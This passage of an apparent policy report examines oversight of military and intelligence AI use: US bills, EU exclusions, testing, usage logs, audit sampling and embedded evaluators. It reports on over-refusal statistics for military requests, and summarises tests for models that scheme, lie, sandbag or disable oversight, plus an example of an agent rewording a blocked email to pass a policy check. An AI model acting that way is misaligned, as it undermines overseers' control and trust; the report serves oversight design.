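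The Senate committee's version is stricter. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that this version would write the "human judgment" standard into law and describe what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. With these records, investigators could examine an attack without relying only on the memories of the people involved.

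The committee would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work as expected against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it could have more to test with far fewer people. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

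The Senate text is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills from Democratic senators. It also does not directly address waivers under Directive 3000.09, so Basumallik and colleagues are unsure whether the deputy secretary could still grant them.

The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. This would make it harder for people to blame the software. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that the House failed to strengthen human oversight, which seems fair when compared with the Senate's technical requirements.

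Three senators' bills, also only proposals, would go further. Gizmodo reports that Adam Schiff's bill would require detailed records of how commanders made decisions and selected targets, and would protect whistleblowers. Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit three military uses of AI, including nuclear launch, according to her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026). *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* reports that a bill Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June would require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses, such as lethal targeting and cyber operations, and to notify Congress.

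### The October bill on AI contractors

Gillibrand, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have also proposed a bill that would make developers report to the Pentagon. It would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue regulations for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

Those companies would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their models' weights, and any break-ins or sabotage. They would also have to report cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding it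 material.

Federal law already punishes knowingly false statements to the government, so a dishonest certification could have consequences regardless of the penalties in the final bill. The $100 million threshold may be harder to apply, because a contract's ceiling can far exceed the amount the Pentagon has committed, as with OpenAI's 2025 agreement. The regulations would need to specify which figure counts.

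The bill would do much more to help the Pentagon oversee its suppliers than to help anyone oversee the Pentagon's own use of AI. Companies would report to the department on the security of their models, not on the orders officials give those models. A developer that cannot see prompts on a classified network could not report misuse anyway.

The bill could become law as part of the larger defence bill. The committee's version of that bill, U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a section titled "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors", which closely matches the subject of the October proposal.

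### Objections about speed and secrecy

The administration's main objection to such rules is that they slow the military down. NSPM-11 accuses earlier governments of "undue bureaucracy", and Hegseth's January memorandum treats slowness as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Vincent reports that defence officials want AI to help them decide faster in a conflict.

Gillibrand replied in June that her aim was "not to stifle technological progress" but to keep humans in charge, as quoted in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Banks defends the October bill as a way to protect America's lead in AI by giving the Pentagon more information about insider threats. Senator Ruben Gallego argues that moving too fast is itself dangerous. He asked the Pentagon how its rewritten weapons directive would prevent friendly fire, and questioned whether 90 days was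 enough time to analyse the risks (Gallego, 2026).

The speed objection is strongest against rules that require approval before a particular operation, since an officer defending a base from missiles cannot wait for a senior official's signature. The objection is much weaker against automatic records, which software can create during an operation and investigators can read afterwards. Approving a type of use in advance would also cause less delay than approving each use, although a new threat might not fit any approved type.

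Basumallik and colleagues raise the related concern that a detailed law could soon become outdated. They suggest letting the rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider them. But the Pentagon could then get rid of a rule by waiting for it to expire, so Congress would have to be ready to renew the rules that worked.

Secrecy is a good reason to restrict who reads a record of targets, but not to avoid keeping one. The existing law on weapons waivers is a compromise in which the committees get an unclassified explanation and sensitive details can go in an annex. Schiff's bill similarly requires records for later review.

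### The European exclusions

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act applies to police use of a system borrowed from a defence ministry, even temporarily. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes must also comply, although the Act does not cover an army's own use of it.

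The Act's military exclusion mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models underlying them, whereas its exclusion for scientific research mentions both. Developers therefore still have duties for the general-purpose models they sell in Europe, including reporting serious incidents involving the most capable ones to the EU's AI Office. It is less clear whether those duties cover a version supplied only to a defence ministry. A government would probably object that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

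Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has generally required police to get approval from a court or an independent authority before using live facial recognition in public. Police must also notify two regulators of each use, and the regulators report to the European Commission every year. The Act excludes national security uses, so it places none of these duties on an intelligence agency that uses the same technology only for that purpose.

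The Act also requires many "high-risk" police systems to generate logs, which the police must keep for at least six months. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Companies that break the Act can face large fines, while each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities.

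The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, has similar exclusions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, human rights obligations and democratic institutions. States that join must report within two years, and periodically after that, on how they apply the convention, but it provides no fines. It takes effect once five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

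Other European law still covers some of the excluded uses. The European Convention on Human Rights applies to intelligence agencies, and its court's requirements for independent approval and detailed records of bulk interception still apply when a language model reads the messages. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU privacy law can also apply when a government makes telecoms companies hand over data, even to a security agency. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are legal. They do not have to publish those reviews, and a state may decide that a model used for intelligence analysis does not need one.

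### How the measures compare

The table compares the measures by the four instruments of accountability. A "proposal" had not become law by early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Usage log | Audit right | Scope limit | Legislative review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | Executive policy | Left to later guidance | No outside auditor | No censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance | No reports to Congress |
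| M-25-21 | Executive policy | Yearly list of uses, not individual prompts | Agencies check themselves; OMB receives waivers | Conditions on high-impact uses; excludes national security systems | Congress can read the public lists |
| Directive 3000.09 | Executive policy; update ordered | No general log of AI use | Senior officials review weapons | Covers weapons only | Statutes require reports on weapons, changes and waivers |
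| Fiscal 2026 defence act | Binding law | No log of prompts | A Pentagon team assesses widely used systems | Leaves permitted uses to the Pentagon | Briefings and a report on advanced AI |
| Fiscal 2027 Senate version | Proposal | Target-selection records and an incident repository | The Pentagon's testing office | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons; human judgment over force | Congress would set the standard |
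| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposal | Contractors' incident reports | The Pentagon receives certifications | Concerns security, not permitted uses | Reports go to the Pentagon |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, applied in stages | Logs for high-risk police systems | Regulators | Excludes purely military and national security uses | Yearly reports on live facial recognition |

The American measures do not require records of most surveillance comparable to the target-selection records proposed in the Senate. If an analyst asked a model to profile a group of protesters, the proposed records would not cover the request because no weapon would be involved. The rules for Section 702 searches might apply if the analyst used Section 702 data, but not if the analyst used data the Pentagon had bought from a company.

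Incident reports have a different weakness. The Senate's repository would collect failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses, so it would miss an official's illegal request if the model carried it out exactly as asked. To catch this kind of abuse, someone has to examine uses where the model worked as expected.

None of the American measures clearly requires an agency to tell Congress that it has received a government exemption. The defence committees should learn within 30 days if the Pentagon waives its reviews for an autonomous weapon, but they may never learn that a developer has removed refusals from a model or agreed to looser terms. Congress could extend the waiver rule to exemptions and require an unclassified notice stating the agency, purpose and expected duration. Covering the CIA and the FBI would require a separate law or a broader provision, because the Pentagon's reporting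 duties do not apply to them.

Congress could also attach a penalty to missed reports. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet objectives set by Congress. A travel restriction is a small penalty, but it takes effect without a lawsuit or a new vote, and it applies to the officials who owe the report.

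## How testing, logging and audit could work on classified networks

No US law in force generally requires an agency to record what its staff ask a language model or to show those records to an outsider. Most of the techniques for doing so already exist. On a classified network, the harder problem is deciding who runs the tests, who reads the records and what they may tell anyone else.

### Who tests a government version

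The Pentagon, which is the customer, and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before they deploy it. The closest thing to a separate government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, NIST. CAISI has reviewed models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release since 2024. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Agree to US Government Oversight of New AI Models* (2026).

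That month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI's staff therefore already handle models somewhat like the ones an intelligence agency might get. But the agreements focus on evaluating models before public release, and Claude Gov has no public release, so a version like it could easily go unevaluated under them.

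CAISI's position is also insecure. Congress has not established its legal status. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A later administration could have them renegotiated again.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, October 2025) proposes a more detailed testing plan. Pistillo and Stix wrote it for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for "scheming", or pursuing unintended goals while hiding them. They point out that outside researchers will probably never examine a model built only for classified networks. Under their plan, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would test the model for eight kinds of misconduct, including lying, sabotaging tasks, deliberately underperforming in tests and disabling its own oversight. A team of people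 would also try to defeat the controls around the model, to see whether those controls would hold if the model were untrustworthy.

Agencies would test first in a controlled environment and then repeat the tests in real operations, beginning with unclassified information and low-stakes work such as document automation. They would set acceptable failure rates in advance so that nobody could adjust the standard to fit the results. For warfighting, the acceptable rate might be zero. Pistillo and Stix concede that nobody can yet name a precise threshold for scheming, so agencies could use the rates only to identify clearly intolerable results.

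The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies were for prototypes, and an agency can award a larger production contract once a prototype meets its "success metrics". If those metrics included the failure rates from the tests, a developer whose model failed would not get the larger contract.

This plan protects well against a model that deceives its users, but like the Senate's proposed incident repository, it would miss abuse by people whose model obeys them. It even counts as a failure "covert whistleblowing", in which a model reports information without telling its user. I think most agencies would insist on that, since a model could misunderstand a situation and leak classified files.

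Reports of abuse therefore have to come from people and records. An overseer would also need a different kind of test, in which testers ask the deployed model for each use the contract forbids and check whether the model or a classifier stops the request.

Congress requires the Pentagon to maintain an independent office for testing weapons in realistic conditions. Hegseth ordered deep cuts to that office in May 2025. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), described some of the office's functions as redundant and non-essential. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the office had 94 employees and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent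 Test Office* (2025).

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon programmes. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They also had less space in which they could handle classified material, which made it harder to oversee classified work. Inspectors of classified AI would need secure workspace too.

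GAO was examining weapons, and a model for intelligence analysis may never appear on the office's list. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute nevertheless sees the cuts as a sign of how the Pentagon approaches AI. She told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon spent on its four AI contracts in 2025. She accepts that some experimental projects may not need such checks. That exception could cover part of the prototype work, but not a model that staff use for real missions.

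### What refusal tests measure

Anthropic published no refusal rates when it announced that Claude Gov refuses less. Two research teams measured how often other models refuse military questions and got very different results.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military, tested 31 public models and three military ones for refusals in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). US Army veterans wrote 221 requests without help from AI, choosing realistic, common ones that a model was likely to refuse. When a reply contained a phrase such as "I can't", a second model judged whether the first had refused, deflected the question or lacked the knowledge. The team counted blank replies separately, because they probably came from a filter outside the model. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

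| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. One question described an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer was that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and feasible precautions are taken. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. The best models answered 95.4% correctly and the weakest 81.1%.

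The difference comes mostly from the questions. The veterans chose requests that models were likely to refuse, whereas Johns and colleagues checked theirs to avoid violent content that might trigger a safety filter. Getting a model to pick the right rule from a list is also easier than getting it to help with a task. GPT-5 Mini, which was given both tests, refused 94.7% of the veterans' requests but at most 1.7% of the questions on military rules. DeepSeek R1 answered more of the veterans' requests than any other public model, yet it refused questions in nine of the twelve categories of the military rules test.

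A refusal rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers asked. EdgeRunner keeps the veterans' requests private on national security grounds, though US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. The company also benefits from evidence that ordinary models refuse too much, but it did publish a refusal rate of 96.7% for one of its own models. Developers have since replaced many of the models in both tests.

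Both teams meant their questions to be legitimate, so they treated refusals as failures. An overseer would also need requests that the model should refuse, such as one to profile peaceful protesters by religion. Running both sets on the public and government versions would show what the exemption changed. A government version that answers far more legitimate requests and still refuses the forbidden ones is a much better trade-off than one that answers everything.

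### What the log should record

Tests use prepared questions, so an overseer needs a usage log to find out what officials actually asked. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the record is trustworthy. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log omits, nobody can determine from the log whether a user complied. For example, if only counter-terrorism staff may use a model and the log does not record each user's unit, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether anyone broke the rule, however many entries it contains.

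Suppose an agency has an exemption for foreign intelligence analysis, and an analyst asks the model to summarise a foreign official's emails. The table covers her request from start to finish, and what the log would also need if she gave the job to an AI agent. The fields for agents draw on Nian and colleagues and on *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

| Stage | Fields for a prompt | Further fields for an agent task |
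|---|---|---|
| Before the request | User, unit, time, reason, case number and the part of the exemption that applies | The official responsible for the whole task, and the agent's permissions |
| The request | Exact wording and all attached files | Every tool the agent used and the exact search or command it sent |
| The system | Model version, standing instructions and active classifiers | Any other agents that took over part of the task |
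| The result | Answer, refusal or block, and any risk score | What each tool returned and which later steps relied on it |
| Afterwards | Copies, exports and reports that used the answer | Blocked attempts, retries, human approvals and a marker for the end of the task |

Blocked attempts are easy to overlook. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was following the rules or working around them.

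*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. These logs could help an auditor explain a strange search. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its behaviour, so the auditor should give more weight to the commands the agent sent.

Logging need not slow users down much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Storing and searching the records is likely to take more resources. *Authorization Architectures* reports that the links between successive steps are the most resource-intensive part to record and search at scale.

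### Protecting the log

The software that carries requests to the model should write the log, because a user or an agent that writes its own record can leave things out. Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection against later changes to the log. At the lowest level, someone can edit an entry without leaving a trace. At the next, people can only add entries, not delete or reorder them.

The third level uses a hash chain. The software calculates a short fingerprint for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If anyone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those that follow. At the highest level, the system also signs entries digitally, so an outsider can verify them without trusting the agency's computers.

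An administrator who controlled the whole system could still change an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. To guard against this, the agency could send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this purpose. On a classified network, a server belonging to an inspector general would probably work better. The inspector general could then detect any later change to the entries without holding a copy of the prompts.

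None of these methods reveals a request that was never logged. An inspector could look for missing requests by comparing the log with the computers' usage figures. If the computers processed far more text than the log shows, the agency would have to explain the difference.

The agency must also decide how long to keep the records. Six months, the minimum that the EU AI Act sets for police logs, would be too short for an inspector who visits once a year. But the log is a large store of private messages, and MI5's case showed how badly an agency can manage such a store. One compromise would be to keep the full text for perhaps two years, keep the basic facts and fingerprints for longer, and suspend deletion during an investigation. If the chain contains only fingerprints of the text, the agency can delete the text without breaking the chain.

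Encryption keys determine who can read the log. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer holds the keys, which suits a company protecting its secrets. With a state agency, the same arrangement would give the agency under inspection sole control of the evidence. The system could instead encrypt each entry so that the agency's compliance staff and the inspector could each open it with their own key. Requiring both keys would protect against a rogue inspector but let the agency block the inspector's access. It would be safer to let the inspector read entries without the agency's key and to log each entry the inspector opens.

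### Reading the log without passing secrets to the developer

An inspector with a security clearance could read the log on the agency's own computers, in a secure room, and send the developer only a short finding, so the developer would not need a key to the log. The finding might include the model version, the contract term that users broke, whether a classifier flagged the violation, and whether there were a few cases or many. The developer could then retrain the model, adjust a classifier or use its rights under the contract.

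If the developer had to reproduce a fault, the inspector could write a prompt that causes the same behaviour but contains no classified facts. Agency officials would check each message for secrets, but they should not be able to change its conclusion. Disputes could go to a congressional committee. When even a bare finding would reveal too much about an operation, only the committee would receive it.

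Keeping the log on the agency's premises also reduces the risk of theft. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Foreign intelligence services would have much more reason to attack an evaluator that held copies of classified prompts.

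### How many sessions an auditor has to read

If the log is too large to read in full, an auditor can calculate how big a random sample to take. Let p be the share of logged sessions that involve misuse. The chance that one randomly chosen session involves no misuse is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n sessions does is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one case of misuse is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

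Suppose one logged session in a thousand is misuse. A sample of 1,000 sessions has about a 63% chance of containing at least one misuse. To reach 95%, the auditor needs about 2,995 sessions, which would take roughly 500 hours to review at ten minutes each. The size of the log makes little difference as long as it is much larger than the sample, so about 2,995 sessions would be enough for a log of a hundred thousand sessions or ten million.

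If half the misuse never reaches the log, the share falls to about 0.0005 and the auditor needs about 5,990 sessions. The larger sample makes up for the lower share, but the auditor still learns nothing about the missing half. If officials keep all their misuse out of the log, the auditor cannot find any of it by sampling the log.

If an auditor reads 2,995 randomly chosen sessions and correctly finds no misuse, the rate of misuse is probably below one in a thousand, but a log of a million sessions could still contain hundreds of abuses. Random sampling is nearly useless for finding a single grave abuse, because the auditor would have to read 950,000 of those million sessions to have a 95% chance of drawing the one that contains it.

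Targeted review can find misuse much more efficiently than random sampling alone. An auditor could start with sessions that mention Americans or journalists, lack a proper reason, include unusually large files or have a high risk score of the kind Claude Gov's monitor produces. If 2% of these sessions were misuse, a random sample of 149 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. But targeting works only for kinds of abuse that the auditor expects, and staff who learn the criteria can avoid meeting them. Auditors should therefore also read a random sample of all sessions, which can reveal unexpected kinds of misuse and gives a fair estimate of the overall rate.

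These calculations cover only the chance that the sample includes a misuse, which the auditor still has to recognise. Since a prompt rarely shows the user's intention, the auditor would need the case file and might have to interview the analyst. A user can also split a forbidden task into several harmless-looking requests, so it may be better to sample by user or by investigation than by session. If auditors recognise only half the misuse they read, they need to read twice as many sessions. If half the misuse is also missing from the log, they need about 12,000 sessions.

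### Three possible auditors

An inspector general could start soonest, because the office already exists, has staff with clearances and can demand records from its department. The Justice Department's inspector general did similar work when he reviewed the FBI's searches. But inspectors general mostly make recommendations and can be dismissed by the president. US law also lets the defense secretary cite national security to stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general, who must then inform Congress.

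A court or judicial commissioner has more power over what happens next, because judges can refuse to approve an agency's procedures or require changes. They are also well placed to settle what a vague term such as "foreign intelligence analysis" covers. But they often depend on what the agency tells them, as the British judges did with MI5, and few could tell from a model's answers whether someone had changed its training.

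An outside evaluator with a security clearance could run the refusal tests, confirm that the deployed model is the one the agency approved, and design the sample of sessions. But an evaluator has no legal power to demand anything. The government can also withdraw the clearance, and the agency can decline to renew the contract. An evaluator would therefore be most useful working for an inspector general or a court, which could enforce access.

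### What AI companies let embedded evaluators see

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators examine developers rather than government users, but their experience shows how access, redaction and publication work when the organisation under review sets the terms.

The terms for outside evaluators have become less restrictive. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026) describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions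 in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The first major report under these terms shows how much even narrow redactions can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what that evidence shows.

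OpenAI's programme is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit, has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves the staff involved and decides any requests for more access. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

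OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed, but he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described six people spending four months inside OpenAI studying training, evaluations and internal use. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had narrowed this to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI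 Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Without the full agreement, outsiders cannot tell who is right. The public learned of the disagreement because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work.

An auditor of a state agency would need that right even more, because the agency could withhold much more by citing secrecy. The auditor could give the full report to a congressional committee, much as Transluce's goes to a board committee, and publish a shorter version that lists every refusal of access. The audit's scope should be set in writing before work starts, and someone outside the agency should settle disputes about it.

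Embedded evaluators could already examine how a developer trained and tested a government version, if the developer and the government agreed. They could not learn from Anthropic how the Pentagon uses Claude, because Anthropic does not have the prompts. Even if a developer holds records of government use, those records would probably count as customer data, which Anthropic can require METR to redact.

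## Who should set the limits

An auditor can check an agency's use of a model only against limits that someone has set, and people disagree about who should set them. The Pentagon and its allies want elected officials to decide, within the law. Anthropic claims a right to withhold its model from certain uses. Civil liberties groups want legislation, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to companies making wartime decisions that are a state's duty.

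### Elected officials and the supplier's veto

The Pentagon argues that a company that sells to the military should accept every lawful use of its product. Americans elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and the law limits what he and his officers may order. In the Pentagon's view, if a supplier can withhold its product during an operation, its unelected head has power over the use of force without answering to the public. The Department of War put this position into its January order on contract language. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on NSPM-11, describes accountability as running from the public through the president to the soldier.

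The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. It adds an argument about the military's dependence on its suppliers. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argues that a company cannot market itself as indispensable, sell to the military, and then decide when the country may use its technology. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to one that becomes part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He argues that even a supplier with no wish to sabotage anything creates a risk if it can withhold or alter something troops need.

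This argument is persuasive for an operation already under way, but Anthropic's two limits had been in the Pentagon's usage policy from the start, so officers could plan around them as they do around a missile's range. Thayer also concedes that a company may refuse the whole sale, so AFPI has to explain why it may not refuse part of it in advance. AFPI answers that the military comes to depend on the product. That is a real problem, but several interchangeable suppliers would solve most of it, and the White House already tells agencies in NSPM-11 to bring in models from multiple vendors.

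Punishing a supplier for its terms could make the military more dependent on its other suppliers. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, warns that companies will reconsider government work if an agency can respond to a dispute over commercial terms by declaring the supplier a security risk. The groups have a commercial interest in this argument, but if fewer companies are willing to sell to the military, it will depend more heavily on those that remain.

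The premise about accountability has a different weakness, because voters can judge officials only for conduct they know about. Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that the Pentagon often hides even basic facts from Congress and the public, including which types of AI system it is adopting and how well they work. Voters also elect Congress, so the principle that elected people should decide supports legislation at least as well as it supports leaving the decision to a defence secretary.

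### What a developer may refuse

Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used in autonomous weapons because it thought them too unreliable. Its argument also assumes that it knows how its models fail and that it should not knowingly supply a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepts that fully autonomous weapons may eventually prove critical to national defence. He says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept. In an email quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the military.

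Manufacturers routinely make this kind of argument, and it is fairly strong when the maker has test results that the buyer lacks. But Khlaaf argues that if Claude is too unreliable to attack targets alone, it is also too unreliable to recommend targets to an officer, because people tend to defer to a machine's answer. She adds that generative models often achieve only about 50% accuracy. That figure is a poor guide to how accurate a model would be at a particular military task, since accuracy varies greatly with the task and the model, and models keep improving.

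Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, writes that Israeli personnel in Gaza approved AI-selected targets within seconds, sometimes checking only that the target was male. She accuses the United States of committing war crimes in Iran by approving targets from Claude in a similar way, an accusation no court has upheld. A reviewer with an hour and the underlying intelligence would be a much better safeguard than one with a few seconds, but Anthropic's limit requires only that a person be involved, not that the person have enough time. In the California case, four organisations filed a brief supporting neither side. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026), they argued that Anthropic's red line overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous systems.

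Amodei argues that the law lags behind AI, and gives surveillance as an example. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but a powerful model can combine them into a picture of someone's whole life, and do this for millions of people. He concludes that Anthropic is not obliged to support a use just because it is legal.

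Engineers can explain what a model could do with such records, but they have no special authority on whether a government should do it. Amodei seems to agree, saying of these risks in an interview quoted by EFF (2026), "I actually do believe it is Congress's job". Anthropic's refusal therefore makes most sense as a stopgap until Congress acts.

A company can also set an odd limit. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) cites a New Yorker story suggesting that Anthropic would have let its models analyse Section 702 data, which includes Americans' messages. Treating that data differently from data the government buys can reasonably be defended, since a court approves the Section 702 procedures and no court approves the purchases. But Anthropic did not have to explain the distinction to the public.

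One developer's refusal may also just send the work to another developer, as happened when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. But without the dispute, few people would have known what the Pentagon wanted. According to a New York Times report that Scott cites, the talks collapsed after the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as location and browsing records.

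### The case for legislation

Civil liberties groups supported Anthropic in court, but they do not want companies to be the main protection against surveillance. *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that agencies acquire huge amounts of sensitive data about Americans, and that AI lets them use it to track movements, monitor speech and profile people at scale. Statutes leave gaps, agencies read the Constitution narrowly, and the means of enforcing existing rights are weak. The groups wrote the brief to show why Anthropic's advocacy mattered to the public. EFF concludes that Congress and the courts should impose the restrictions, because nobody's privacy should depend on negotiations between a technology company and the government.

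Two cases cited in the brief illustrate why a new law that relied only on private lawsuits could easily fail. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. In 2021 an appeals court dismissed Wikimedia's lawsuit over NSA surveillance because continuing it would have risked exposing state secrets. To avoid these problems, the law would need to give an inspector or a court access to the agency's records.

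One objection to leaving the limits to Congress is that it has had years to act. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate blocked it. Congress could also decide to authorise the practice. The case for legislation doesn't settle what a developer should do in the meantime, but a developer could accept that case and still refuse temporarily.

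Legislation still has advantages that contracts lack. It can bind every supplier and every agency, so officials cannot escape it by switching models. It can also create a right to inspect records, and people who object to the rules can vote for representatives who would change them.

### Duties that belong to the state

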